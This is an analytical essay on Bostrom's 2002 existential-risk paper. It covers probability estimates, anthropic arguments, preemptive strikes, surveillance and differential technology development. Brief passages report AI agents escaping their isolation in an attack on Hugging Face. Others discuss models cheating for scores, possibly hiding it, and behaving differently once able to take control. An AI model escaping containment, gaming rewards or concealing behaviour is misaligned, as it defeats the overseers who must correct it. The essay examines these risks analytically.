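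Bostrom concedes in a note that people have experienced milder versions of some existential risks, such as asteroid impacts. In 1908 an object about 60 metres across felled trees up to 40 km away in Siberia. An object more than a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every half a million years, and one would probably have to be 3 to 10 km across to cause human extinction. Small impacts are much more common than large ones, so scientists can count them and estimate how often large ones occur.

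Researchers can learn about large asteroids from small ones because the same physical laws govern both. For other hazards, smaller events are less informative. A government can learn about its warning system from a failed missile alarm, but not how much soot would rise from a hundred burning cities. Even a long series of pandemics with survivors is a poor guide to a virus designed to kill everyone.

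People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986. Seals in the shuttle's boosters had been damaged on earlier flights, but the shuttles had returned safely and NASA kept flying. The engineers saw those flights as evidence of danger, while managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

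Bostrom's claim that there is no opportunity to learn from errors fits bangs much better than disasters that leave survivors. The subjects of a permanent world dictatorship might understand how their ancestors had let it take power, and historians in a collapsed civilization might know which resources earlier generations should have saved. Both groups could learn from the error but could not correct it. A whimper might also allow a long period in which people could see the decline beginning and still stop it. Trial and error could work during that period, provided they recognized when the decline would become irreversible.

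### One critical try, or many small ones

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) apply the argument to AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Researchers can study and correct systems that are too weak to overpower humanity. But if someone builds one that is strong enough, the methods developed on weaker systems have to work the first time, because nobody would survive a failure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test the parts on the ground, but they can't bring the probe back for repairs after launch.

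The usual alternative is iterative deployment, in which developers release gradually more capable systems and fix the faults that appear in use. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, gives some support to this approach. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they think how fast its effects arrive will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on AI's capabilities. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. If they are right about the pace, many mistakes should show up while people can still correct them.

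Both views accept that people can learn a great deal from weaker systems. They disagree about whether those lessons will still apply to a system that could win a conflict with humanity. A machine that cooperates when it has no chance of taking control might behave differently when it has one, and no test on a weaker machine can fully reproduce that situation. Slow adoption by businesses and governments would not help much if the dangerous system were still inside a laboratory. But if the machine still depended on people for access to factories and money, they might have time to correct it.

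OpenAI called its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 a "warning shot". Failures like this are better evidence about more capable systems than successes are. If these agents could get around their isolation, stronger ones could probably get around the same safeguards. But even if OpenAI repairs the safeguards and they hold against its next model, a later model may still defeat them by finding weaknesses its predecessors missed.

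The agents' motives come from training, so it is harder to say whether they will carry over. If models cheat to get a better score, developers might train them to stop, or might accidentally train them to hide it. The number of known incidents would fall in either case.

The model-error formula matters less for AI than for accelerators, because it makes a large difference only when somebody has calculated a very small risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". The difficulty with AI is that experts have no agreed calculation to check.

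### The abuse of foresight

If people cannot wait for a disaster to prove that a danger is real, they have to act on predictions. In 2013 Bostrom warned that foresight can be abused. A government that wanted new powers could announce a coming catastrophe and insist that waiting for evidence would be fatal. If nothing happened, the government could claim to have prevented the catastrophe.

Some of the methods that Ord and colleagues recommend for finding mistakes could also make this harder. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe could say how often smaller disasters of the same kind should occur, so that others can check the prediction against the record. Other researchers could repeat the calculations independently. Ord and colleagues also suggest that one team assess the risk while a second tries to show that it is real, and that each criticize the other's work. That arrangement suits a laboratory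 that wants to run an experiment, but if a government is seeking emergency powers, the second team should try to show that the danger is exaggerated.

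## How likely an existential disaster is

Bostrom wrote in 2002 that setting the probability of an existential disaster below 25% "would be misguided" and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this his subjective opinion and gave no calculation. He added that the subject would deserve very serious attention even if the probability were only about 1%.

He also gave no time limit, which makes the figure hard to interpret. A 25% risk within one century is far more alarming than the same risk spread evenly over ten, which is less than 3% per century. Over a long enough period, any constant risk makes disaster almost certain. At 3% per century, humanity would have less than a 5% chance of lasting 10,000 years. Anyone who puts the total risk for all time at 25% must therefore expect the danger to fall almost to zero at some point, as Bostrom later said it would once humanity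 reached technological maturity.

### Adding up the hazards

In Bostrom's direct method, the chance of success is one minus the sum of the hazards' probabilities. With three hazards of 10% each:

chance of success = 1 − (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 70%

This is correct if at most one of the disasters can happen, so that each 10% is the chance that this particular hazard is the one that ends humanity's prospects. If the hazards are independent, humanity has to escape all three:

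chance of success = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%

Adding the risks together overstates the danger because it counts futures in which two of the disasters would have happened twice. The error is small for small risks, but four independent risks of 30% add up to 120%, when the chance of at least one disaster is really 76%. Adding the risks and multiplying the chances of escaping each one both give wrong answers if the hazards have a common cause. A war between great powers could make both an engineered pandemic and a careless race to superintelligence more likely. If three 10% hazards always struck together, the chance of avoiding them all would be 90%, compared with 73% if they were independent.

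Bostrom lists some questions that anyone making a direct estimate would have to answer, such as whether superintelligence will arrive before advanced nanotechnology and how long governments could keep nanotechnology under strict control. He ranks the hazards but doesn't assign them probabilities, so nobody can reconstruct the 25% from his paper. He writes that the indirect arguments add important constraints, but he has no room to explain the details.

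### The silence of space

Apart from the simulation argument, Bostrom's main indirect evidence is the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of extraterrestrial life. If life often arose on Earth-like planets and colonized space, people would probably have noticed. Bostrom concludes that at least one step from an Earth-like planet to a visible civilization must be extremely improbable, a step Hanson had named the Great Filter. If humanity has not already passed it, it lies ahead, and nearly every civilization may destroy itself soon after developing a particular technology.

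Bostrom thinks the filter could easily be in the past. The emergence of self-replicating molecules, complex cells or sexual reproduction may have been a fluke. He also mentions oxygen breathing, but explains in a note that it may have evolved late only because oxygen took hundreds of millions of years to build up in the atmosphere. He concludes that we can infer little about humanity's chances from the argument, but that this would change if someone found life that had arisen independently on another planet.

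Suppose a person is 70% confident that the filter is the origin of life, 20% that it is some later step before humans, and 10% that it lies ahead. If a probe found microbes on Mars that had originated independently of life on Earth, the origin of life could hardly be the filter, and the chance that it lies ahead would rise to 10/30, or 33%. Finding animals that had originated independently would raise that chance further, because it would also eliminate some of the later steps.

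In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord questioned whether the silence needs a special explanation. People usually estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying best guesses for each step, but scientists' uncertainty about some steps covers many orders of magnitude. If the galaxy is equally likely to have 1,000 other civilizations or none, the expected number is 500, yet an empty galaxy would not be surprising. Using ranges instead of single guesses, the three put the chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe at between 39% and 85%. This supports Bostrom's verdict, since an empty sky is weak evidence of future disaster if it was quite likely anyway.

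### The Doomsday argument

About 100 billion people have been born so far, and the Doomsday argument treats each as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. Suppose the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and someone starts out only 1% confident in the smaller number. A random person is 1,000 times as likely to have any particular early place in the smaller group, so:

odds of the smaller total = (1 / 99) × 1,000 ≈ 10 to 1

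The person should now be about 91% confident that most of human history is already over. Bostrom allows that the argument may be sound in theory, but says some of the conditions for applying it do not hold in humanity's case. He refers readers to his other work for the reasons.

Another way to escape the conclusion is the self-indication assumption, according to which a person's own existence is evidence that many people exist. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), a blogger who defends the assumption in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, explains that someone's existence is ten times as likely if there are ten times as many people they might be. In the example above, this favours the larger total by 1,000 to 1, which cancels the Doomsday argument and returns the person's estimate to 1%. Oddly, however, the assumption also implies that a person's existence is infinitely strong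 evidence that the universe contains infinitely many people.

### Good-story bias

Bostrom also suggests that films and novels distort people's sense of which futures are realistic. Few people would pay to see a film in which humanity goes extinct without warning, so that outcome may seem less plausible than a heroic war against robots. He would correct for this by raising his probability estimates for dull disasters and lowering those for exciting ones, and possibly by raising his estimate of the total probability.

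Bostrom does not measure this good-story bias, and the research he cites on other biases is mixed. In one survey, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten in their field, but in another, the public overestimated many ordinary health risks. Correcting for the bias would also lower the estimated probability of some risks on his own list, such as robots that eat the biosphere and a machine that dismantles the solar system, because they make good stories.

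### Natural hazards and the anthropic shadow

Natural hazards have a long record to check. Bostrom's 2002 figure for asteroids and comets at least 1 km across implies a 1 in 5,000 chance of an impact per century. At the time, astronomers had catalogued only a small fraction of the dangerous objects. They have since traced the paths of 95% of asteroids that large, and ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the chance of an impact in the coming century at 1 in 120,000. The risk in Bostrom's subjective sense fell because astronomers learned where the asteroids were going, not because any asteroid changed course.

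| Event | Typical interval | Would it kill everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Eruption the size of Toba, 74,000 years ago | 60,000 to 6 million years | Volcanologists doubt it |
| Lava floods lasting many thousands of years | 20 to 30 million years | Conceivably |
| Nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst | 250 to 500 million years | It could badly damage the ozone layer |

The risk from natural disease is harder to judge from the record because conditions have changed. Bostrom asks what would have happened if AIDS had been as contagious as the common cold, and points out that travel, trade in food and city life now help infections spread. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics brought by Europeans killed about 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. But he knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic alone could kill everyone, and thinks it more plausible that a pandemic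 would be one of several contributing causes.

For all natural hazards together, the upper bound of 1 in 870,000 per year, which ÓhÉigeartaigh takes from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019), fits a simple calculation. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old. If the yearly risk were 1 in 870,000, the chance of lasting that long would be

e^(−2,000,000 / 870,000) ≈ 10%

A higher risk would make humanity's long survival even more surprising. The bound comes to about 1 in 8,700 per century, far below 25%. The risk researcher Seth Baum cautions that the bound doesn't account for the fragility of modern civilization. Early humans did not depend on power grids or imported grain, so a disaster they survived might do more damage now.

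The other objection is the observation selection effect. In a 2010 paper, Milan Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom used the term "anthropic shadow" for the catastrophes that this effect hides from a planet's history. If half of 1,000 planets suffer an enormous eruption, and nine out of ten such eruptions prevent observers from ever evolving, then observers appear on 500 planets without an eruption and 50 with one. They find an eruption in only about 9% of their planets' histories, although the true rate is 50%.

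Whether this should change anyone's estimate is disputed. The shadow disappears under the self-indication assumption, because safer conditions produce more observers, so each observer's existence is evidence of safer conditions. Some evidence is also unaffected. Astronomers can count asteroids directly, and craters on the Moon would be visible even if lunar impacts had been far more common.

The age of the human species provides another check. In 2002 Bostrom wondered whether people in a dangerous universe should expect to be "more primitive humans than we are". *Homo sapiens* is roughly 200,000 years old. If half of all human-like species died out every 10,000 years, only about one in a million would last that long, so most observers would probably belong to a much younger species. Bostrom thought that settling the question required a theory of which observers to count. Snyder-Beattie and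 colleagues concluded that survivorship bias was unlikely to affect their bounds.

None of this applies to recently invented weapons and machines, which have no comparable record. Bostrom's 25% therefore depends almost entirely on the man-made hazards.

### Later estimates

For *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom polled participants at a conference in Oxford and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". In *The Precipice*, Ord gave personal estimates that he meant to show only "the right order of magnitude" (quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*).

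The most careful attempt at an estimate is a 2022 tournament, which its organizers describe in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The 169 participants included specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two. In May and June 2026 the same institute questioned a panel of AI experts for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. A revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a figure from the prediction website Metaculus. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

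| Who | Method | Period | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Personal judgment | None given | Existential disaster | At least 25% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Informal poll, median | Before 2100 | Human extinction | 19% |
| Ord, 2020 | Personal judgment | Next 100 years | Existential catastrophe | 1 in 6 |
| Specialists, 2022 | Tournament, median | By 2100 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 6% |
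| Superforecasters, 2022 | Tournament, median | By 2100 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 1% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Survey, median | None given | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI | 5% |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Online forecasts, mean | By 2100 | Extinction or near-extinction | 5% |
| AI experts, 2026 | Panel, median | By 2100, if AI advances rapidly by 2030 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 15% |
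| Language models, 2026 | Same question as AI researchers, median | None given | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI | 10% |

The 2008 poll and Ord's estimate give similar figures but measure different things. Ord's one in six includes permanent collapse and tyranny as well as extinction, although *The Economics of p(doom)* reports it as a probability of extinction. The two estimates are also not independent, since Sandberg, Bostrom and Ord all worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. The choice of average matters too. The AI researchers' median was 5%, but their mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high answers.

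The tournament offers a check on the direct method. Hadshar, writing with the institute, lists the superforecasters' median estimates for extinction by 2100 as 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war and much less from pathogens and natural causes. These add up to about 0.47%, but when the organizers asked the same people for the total risk, the median was 1%. Medians need not add up, and some of the difference may reflect dangers nobody listed. People may also handle such small probabilities badly. In a separate survey of the public, answers were about a million times lower when researchers asked for odds instead of percentages.

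The specialists and superforecasters disagreed most about AI, for which the specialists' median was 3%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of debate, despite prizes for persuasive reasoning. Selection may explain part of the gap, since about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk is a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

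Some of the short-range questions now have answers. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of the tournament. The result weakens the case for the superforecasters' low estimate of the risk from AI, but probably not enough to bring them into agreement with the specialists. Hadshar reports that in a follow-up survey, superforecasters raised their median estimate only to 1% when assuming that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070, while the specialists raised theirs to 6%. Across all the questions answered so far, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a participant's accuracy did not predict how much risk they saw.

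The two 2026 studies do little to settle how likely an existential disaster is. The expert panel estimated the risk of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, but humanity could usually recover from that, and a bloodless permanent tyranny would not count. The panel's answers mainly show how much depends on AI, since the experts put the risk of such a disaster from AI at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Kauk thinks the language models' agreement probably reflects what people have written, including published polls, so it should not count as a new set of opinions.

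### Doubts about the numbers

Thorstad told Leah Pierson and Sophie Gibert, in their podcast episode *David Thorstad*, that he does not think existential risk is very high. He admires effective altruists' work on poverty and health because good evidence supports it, but thinks the more speculative claims about humanity's future lack such evidence. He has also argued that Ord's estimates of the existential risk from climate change and engineered pandemics are too high.

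The table of natural hazards partly supports this complaint. The probabilities are tiny where scientists can count events, and the large ones are all for hazards that nobody can observe in advance. Confident experts have also been wrong. Bostrom mentions in a note that the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly thought it "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it.

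Thin evidence does not show that the risk is low. People who refuse to estimate the risk still have to decide how much to spend on prevention, and stating a number at least lets others see the assumption behind that decision. ÓhÉigeartaigh accepts that Ord's estimates contain some guesswork but still reports them, because there is little besides expert judgment to use for unprecedented dangers.

Thorstad also argues that even if humanity survives this century, later dangers would probably destroy it. Bentham's Bulldog replies that humanity has a reasonable chance of reaching a state in which the risk of extinction is almost zero. If so, a high risk now would be compatible with a long future. But Thorstad doubts that the risk is high now, and this reply does not show that it is.

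## Preemption, differential development and the place of space colonization

Bostrom thought that even a 1% chance of existential disaster would deserve very serious attention, so the policy advice in his 2002 paper does not depend on settling the probability. He calls his recommendations tentative. The first is to do more research, and the third includes an argument for attacking a country that has not attacked anyone.

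### Research and an international framework

Bostrom's first recommendation is to study existential risks and make the public aware of them. He complains that there is more scholarly work on the habits of the dung fly than on these risks. Because the field was so small, he thought a million dollars could greatly increase research, while the same sum would achieve almost nothing for world peace. By 2013 he also worried that established disciplines might spend new money on minor risks that suited their existing methods and neglect larger ones such as superintelligence and totalitarianism.

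Bostrom's second recommendation is an international framework for sharing the costs of prevention. Individual countries have too little incentive to pay, and in 2013 he added that even a world government would spend too little, because most of the people who would benefit have not been born and cannot pay their share.

Some dangers also require every country to cooperate. If 190 countries each had a 99% chance of signing a treaty, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would sign is

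0.99¹⁹⁰ ≈ 15%

The last country to sign could also demand nearly everything the treaty was worth to the rest. Bostrom warns that such demands could make it impossible to buy off every reluctant government, even if all of them would be better off with the treaty.

Later proposals have been more modest. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), with help from more than 50 researchers and policymakers, chose three from over 100 suggestions: rules for geoengineering research, international exercises to prepare for severe engineered pandemics, and wider diplomatic support for reducing existential risk.

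### The argument for a preemptive strike

Since agreement may be impossible, Bostrom wants powerful countries to be ready to act without it as a last resort. He argues from an imaginary case, which has these steps:

1. A leading laboratory has just built a general-purpose assembler.
2. Scientists can already predict that dangerous replicators will be much easier to build than a reliable defence.
3. Secrecy has failed. Most of the research is public, replicator designs may be on the internet, and other laboratories will soon have assemblers.
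4. If assemblers spread without controls, somebody will eventually release a replicator that destroys the biosphere.
5. Temporary limits on their use, with thorough monitoring, could prevent this until defences are ready.
6. One country refuses to accept the limits, and all attempts at persuasion fail.
7. Other countries may therefore use force, or threaten it, to make that country comply.

Bostrom regards the refusal itself as an act of aggression, because it would endanger the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. Earlier in the paper, he writes that respect for national sovereignty is "not a legitimate excuse" for failing to act against a major existential risk.

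He also says the attack should be only as strong as needed to reduce the threat to an acceptable level. It may be right to compensate the country's people, many of whom would bear little or no blame for their leaders' decisions. He wants public discussion well in advance, because democracies find it hard to act before they have seen what is at stake, and waiting for a demonstration of this threat could mean the end of the world.

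Torres has cited Bostrom's support for preemptive violence as a reason to fear longtermism. But Bostrom's argument for preemption does not depend on concern for future generations, because the replicators would kill everyone now alive. If all the premises were true, many people with no interest in the far future would accept the conclusion.

The argument also relies on the unstated premise that force would work. Bostrom's third step gives a reason to doubt this. Bombing one country's laboratory would not remove published research from the internet, and assemblers do not need large factories that an air force could find. The attackers might have to occupy the country and inspect it for years.

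### False alarms, motives and retaliation

An attack reduces existential risk only if, roughly,

p × q > r

where p is the chance that the country's programme would cause an existential disaster, q is the chance that the attack would prevent this, and r is the chance that the attack would itself cause one, perhaps by starting a nuclear war.

Bostrom's example assumes that p is high. If p is 90%, q is 80% and r is 5%, the attack removes 72 percentage points of risk and adds 5. If p is only 5% and q is 50%, with r unchanged, the attack removes 2.5 points and adds 5. Neither calculation includes the people who would die in the attack.

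Governments could easily overestimate p. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 suspected programmes are dangerous, and that intelligence agencies judge 90% of both the dangerous and the harmless ones correctly. They would flag 45 dangerous programmes and 95 harmless ones, so if governments attacked every flagged programme, about two-thirds of the attacks would be mistakes. In 2003, the year after Bostrom's paper appeared, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq because of suspected weapons of mass destruction that inspectors then failed to find.

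Mistakes also become more likely when more countries can act alone. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) calls this the "unilateralist's curse" and applies it to publishing dangerous secrets. It applies equally to preemptive attacks. If ten countries could attack, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to do so, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

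A government may also have other reasons for wanting a war. Bostrom's 2013 warning about the abuse of foresight covers "self-serving aggressive action", which could easily increase existential risk. He mentions, as one remedy, keeping the total amount of public fear roughly constant, so that people who worry more about existential risk worry less about, say, terrorist attacks that kill a few thousand. This might restrain security agencies, but it would hardly stop a government that already wanted to weaken a rival.

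The danger of retaliation depends on the target. The countries most likely to build a revolutionary technology first are major powers, and most of those have nuclear weapons. The preemptive action Bostrom argues for is therefore most practical against the countries least likely to build such a technology first.

The argument for preemption has a close historical precedent. In the late 1940s Bertrand Russell argued that the United States should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. John von Neumann, who reportedly thought nuclear war was certain (p close to 1), favoured attacking first. The United States did not attack, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the nuclear war has not happened. The United States may have been lucky as well as wise to hold back, but the episode shows how confidently a brilliant adviser can assert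 the high probability that the argument requires.

### From emergency force to permanent surveillance

In 2019 Bostrom considered what it would take to be safe from such technologies in general. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white or grey, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. For example, physicists might have discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

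Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless governments gain much stronger powers. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade, so it includes disasters that are not existential. Bostrom does not claim the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

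The first power is policing that can stop almost anyone from carrying out a forbidden act. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion that is 8,000 people, and police who stopped 99% of them would still miss 80. He therefore describes an extreme system in which everyone wears a necklace with cameras and microphones, and AI watches for suspicious behaviour. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1% of world output.

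The other power is global governance strong enough to make every country cooperate. Bostrom compares a country that refused to monitor its citizens, even if its reason was that its constitution protected their privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. To prevent devastation, he says, this governance could in theory consist of one superpower able to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. This extends his 2002 argument for force into a more permanent arrangement.

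Bostrom acknowledges that these powers could lead to lasting tyranny, and he does not say whether the world should create them. He considers them early mainly because a black ball might leave only hours or days to respond, too little time to build a surveillance system. But the next government could misuse a system kept on standby. Heavy surveillance might even make more people angry enough to want to destroy civilization.

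### Threats to sabotage AI projects

Recent versions of the preemption argument concern AI. In a 2023 article in *TIME*, Yudkowsky called for an international agreement to halt the development of the most advanced AI, and said that member countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it. His proposal closely resembles Bostrom's plan, with a data centre in place of the assembler.

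*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a different approach, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), modelled on nuclear deterrence. Each major power would expect its rivals to sabotage any attempt to dominate the world through AI, so none would try. MAIM does not need a coalition to decide which country is irresponsible, because each power threatens all the others.

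According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip supplies. The paper cites as precedents the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes. These campaigns were one-sided, so they are weak evidence about two rivals who can sabotage each other. North Korea also built nuclear weapons despite the cyberattacks.

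Deterrence also requires each side to see what the other is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions whether either side could. A missile launch is conspicuous, but a data centre training a dangerous system may look from outside much like one doing ordinary work. A government could attack the wrong one or notice the right one too late. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, points out that the plan assumes there is some level of progress that rivals can detect and interrupt in time.

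*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence is better than a race, because mutual threats would slow both sides down. But if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, missile strikes would be the only credible threat left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that capable countries would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, and that the right measures could make those threats more stable. This is a fair reason to plan for sabotage, but it does not show that the threats would prevent a war. Others would rather reduce the incentive to attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic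 Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience. Resilience makes an attack less tempting because the attack would achieve less, and a country that expects to withstand an attack has less reason to strike first.

### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom's fourth recommendation, differential technological development, starts from the difficulty of banning profitable technologies. Bans are hard to enforce because there are many independent countries, surveillance is limited, and some technologies need neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because a few violations do little harm, but a single violation involving a replicator that can live in the wild could be fatal to humanity.

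Even if a dangerous technology and the defence against it are both inevitable, governments and researchers may be able to change when each arrives. Suppose that dangerous replicators exist before any defence, and that each month there is a 1% chance of someone using them. If the defence takes five years, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or 45%. If it takes one year, the chance is 11%. Speeding up the defence or delaying the replicators could therefore prevent disaster.

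In nanotechnology, Bostrom wants defences in place before many independent powers can attack. In biology, he would promote vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostic tests, and delay the development of biological weapons. He would also promote information technology, ways of enhancing human intelligence, and surveillance, preferably a kind that also lets citizens watch the authorities.

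Scientists sometimes excuse dangerous work by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. In 2019 Bostrom replied that each researcher has some effect on the date of a discovery. If a researcher had none, the work would be a waste of money.

Bostrom says in 2002 that a development which helps attack and defence equally is neutral, unless "countries we identify as responsible" make it, in which case it is useful for staying ahead of potential enemies. This advice could encourage an arms race, because every government is likely to identify itself as responsible.

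### Whether superintelligence should come first

Bostrom wanted superintelligence early, although he listed it among the existential risks. He argued that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it could advise on policy and speed up nanotechnology enough to shorten the time between the development of replicators and of defences against them. Developing nanotechnology first, he thought, would do little to make superintelligence safer.

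He allows one exception. If it is important to reach superintelligence by uploading human minds rather than by building AI, nanotechnology should perhaps come first, because it would make uploading much easier.

For illustration, suppose that AI has a 30% chance of causing disaster and nanotechnology a 20% chance, which falls to 2% if a safe superintelligence already exists. The chance of surviving both is:

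| Order | Calculation | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence first | 0.70 × 0.98 | 69% |
| Nanotechnology first | 0.80 × 0.70 | 56% |
| Nanotechnology first, and the delay cuts the AI risk to 10% | 0.80 × 0.90 | 72% |

Bostrom's conclusion holds in the first two rows, where the risk from AI is the same whenever it arrives. It fails in the third, where researchers use the extra time to make AI safer. In his own 2026 model, waiting can also make a launch less dangerous. The original reason for hurrying has also weakened, because the kind of nanotechnology he feared has made little progress. Engineered viruses may still be a reason to hurry, if superintelligence would help defenders more than attackers.

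### Telling defence from offence

In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea into a general principle for governments and funders, which they called differential technology development. They distinguished three kinds of technology that reduce risk, all of which have examples in the nanotechnology debate. A safety technology changes the dangerous technology itself, for example by making a replicator depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature. A defensive technology, such as the active shield, protects against the dangerous one. A substitute provides the same benefits more safely, like the non-replicating factories that Drexler came to prefer.

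Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration" in 2023. He wants faster progress in technologies that favour defence, such as better air filtration and more secure software, and distrusts plans that concentrate power in one government or company. His proposal is almost the opposite of Bostrom's 2019 remedy, although both start from the order in which technologies are invented. Because faster defences alone might not be enough, Buterin also considered, in a 2025 follow-up, giving the world a way to cut its available computing power drastically for a year or two in an emergency.

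Researchers have applied similar reasoning to other fields. Those who warned in 2024 about mirror bacteria applied differential development when they asked scientists not to create the organism but to continue useful work on mirror molecules. Hendrycks and colleagues use the balance between offence and defence to judge which AI abilities should spread. They worry that catastrophes would be easier to cause if AI systems capable of hacking or virology were widely available.

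The main objection to differential development is that people often can't tell in advance whether a technology will do more to protect or to harm. The Australian researchers who made the deadly mousepox virus were trying to control pests. A missile shield is defensive, but a country with one may feel safer about attacking first. In 1994 Carl Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro warned that a system able to push asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it.

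Bostrom accepts part of this objection. Differential development makes sense only if there is some clue beforehand to the colour of at least some balls. He thinks it is clear enough that scientists should not work on biological weapons or on laser methods that would make it easier to enrich uranium for bombs, and that they should think twice before speeding up DNA synthesis machines. He also concedes that the strategy only gains time. No order of invention will solve the problem if destruction remains easier than defence even at technological maturity.

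### Asteroids, accelerators and epidemics

The fifth recommendation is to fund programmes against particular hazards. Besides the watchdog for physics experiments, Bostrom suggests more money for tracking asteroids. He also wants better monitoring, stocks of antidotes, civil defence and rehearsals of emergency quarantine to protect against epidemics. He thinks such measures would probably be worth the cost even without any existential risk, and the millions of deaths from COVID-19 support this view.

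Asteroid defence has made the most progress. Astronomers have found nearly all the largest nearby asteroids, and in 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small one and changed its orbit. It helps that any country with a space industry could build such a defence alone, as Bostrom wrote in 2013. But asteroid impact was already among the smallest risks on his list.

Bostrom offered no cheap programme for countering nanotechnology risks or the evolutionary whimper. He recommended moving gradually from national security based on each country's own strength to an international system that could prevent arms races, but did not specify which policies would achieve this.

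### Colonies in space

Bostrom does not mention space colonization in any of his 2002 policy recommendations, although it is a familiar answer to the danger of extinction. He discusses it mainly as a hazard, citing the colonization race that Hanson described.

Other people were recommending space colonization at the time. In his 1996 book, Leslie treats settlements beyond the Earth as a form of insurance. In October 2001 the physicist Stephen Hawking said he did not think humanity would survive another thousand years unless it spread into space.

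The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had made a more mathematical case in 1993. If people today are at a random point in humanity's history, there is a 95% chance that they are in the middle 95% of it. The future would then be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past:

200,000 years / 39 ≈ 5,100 years

200,000 years × 39 = 7.8 million years

Gott thought colonizing space could improve humanity's chances of survival, and that people should do it while they still had space programmes. The case for colonies doesn't depend on his estimate of how long humanity will last, which has much the same weakness as the Doomsday argument, since it leaves out everything else people know about the dangers ahead.

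In 2003 Bostrom saw colonization as a source of value because other star systems could support an enormous number of good lives. But he thought safety mattered far more than speed. If the resources of space remain usable for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses about 1% of them, so it would be worth waiting that long to reduce existential risk by one percentage point.

In 2013, Bostrom cited the protection offered by space colonies as one reason why existential risk should be low after technological maturity. He did not propose colonies as a way to reach maturity safely.

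How much a colony would help depends on the hazard. The table assumes a settlement on Mars that can survive indefinitely without supplies from Earth.

| Hazard | Would the colony help? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid hits the Earth | Yes | The damage stays on one planet |
| Accelerator accident turns the Earth into a black hole | Yes | Mars would continue in its orbit |
| Nuclear war | Probably | It helps unless the war spreads to Mars |
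| Engineered virus | Probably | A journey of several months acts as a quarantine, unless the virus stays hidden for longer |
| Self-replicating robots | Perhaps | An attacker could send some to Mars |
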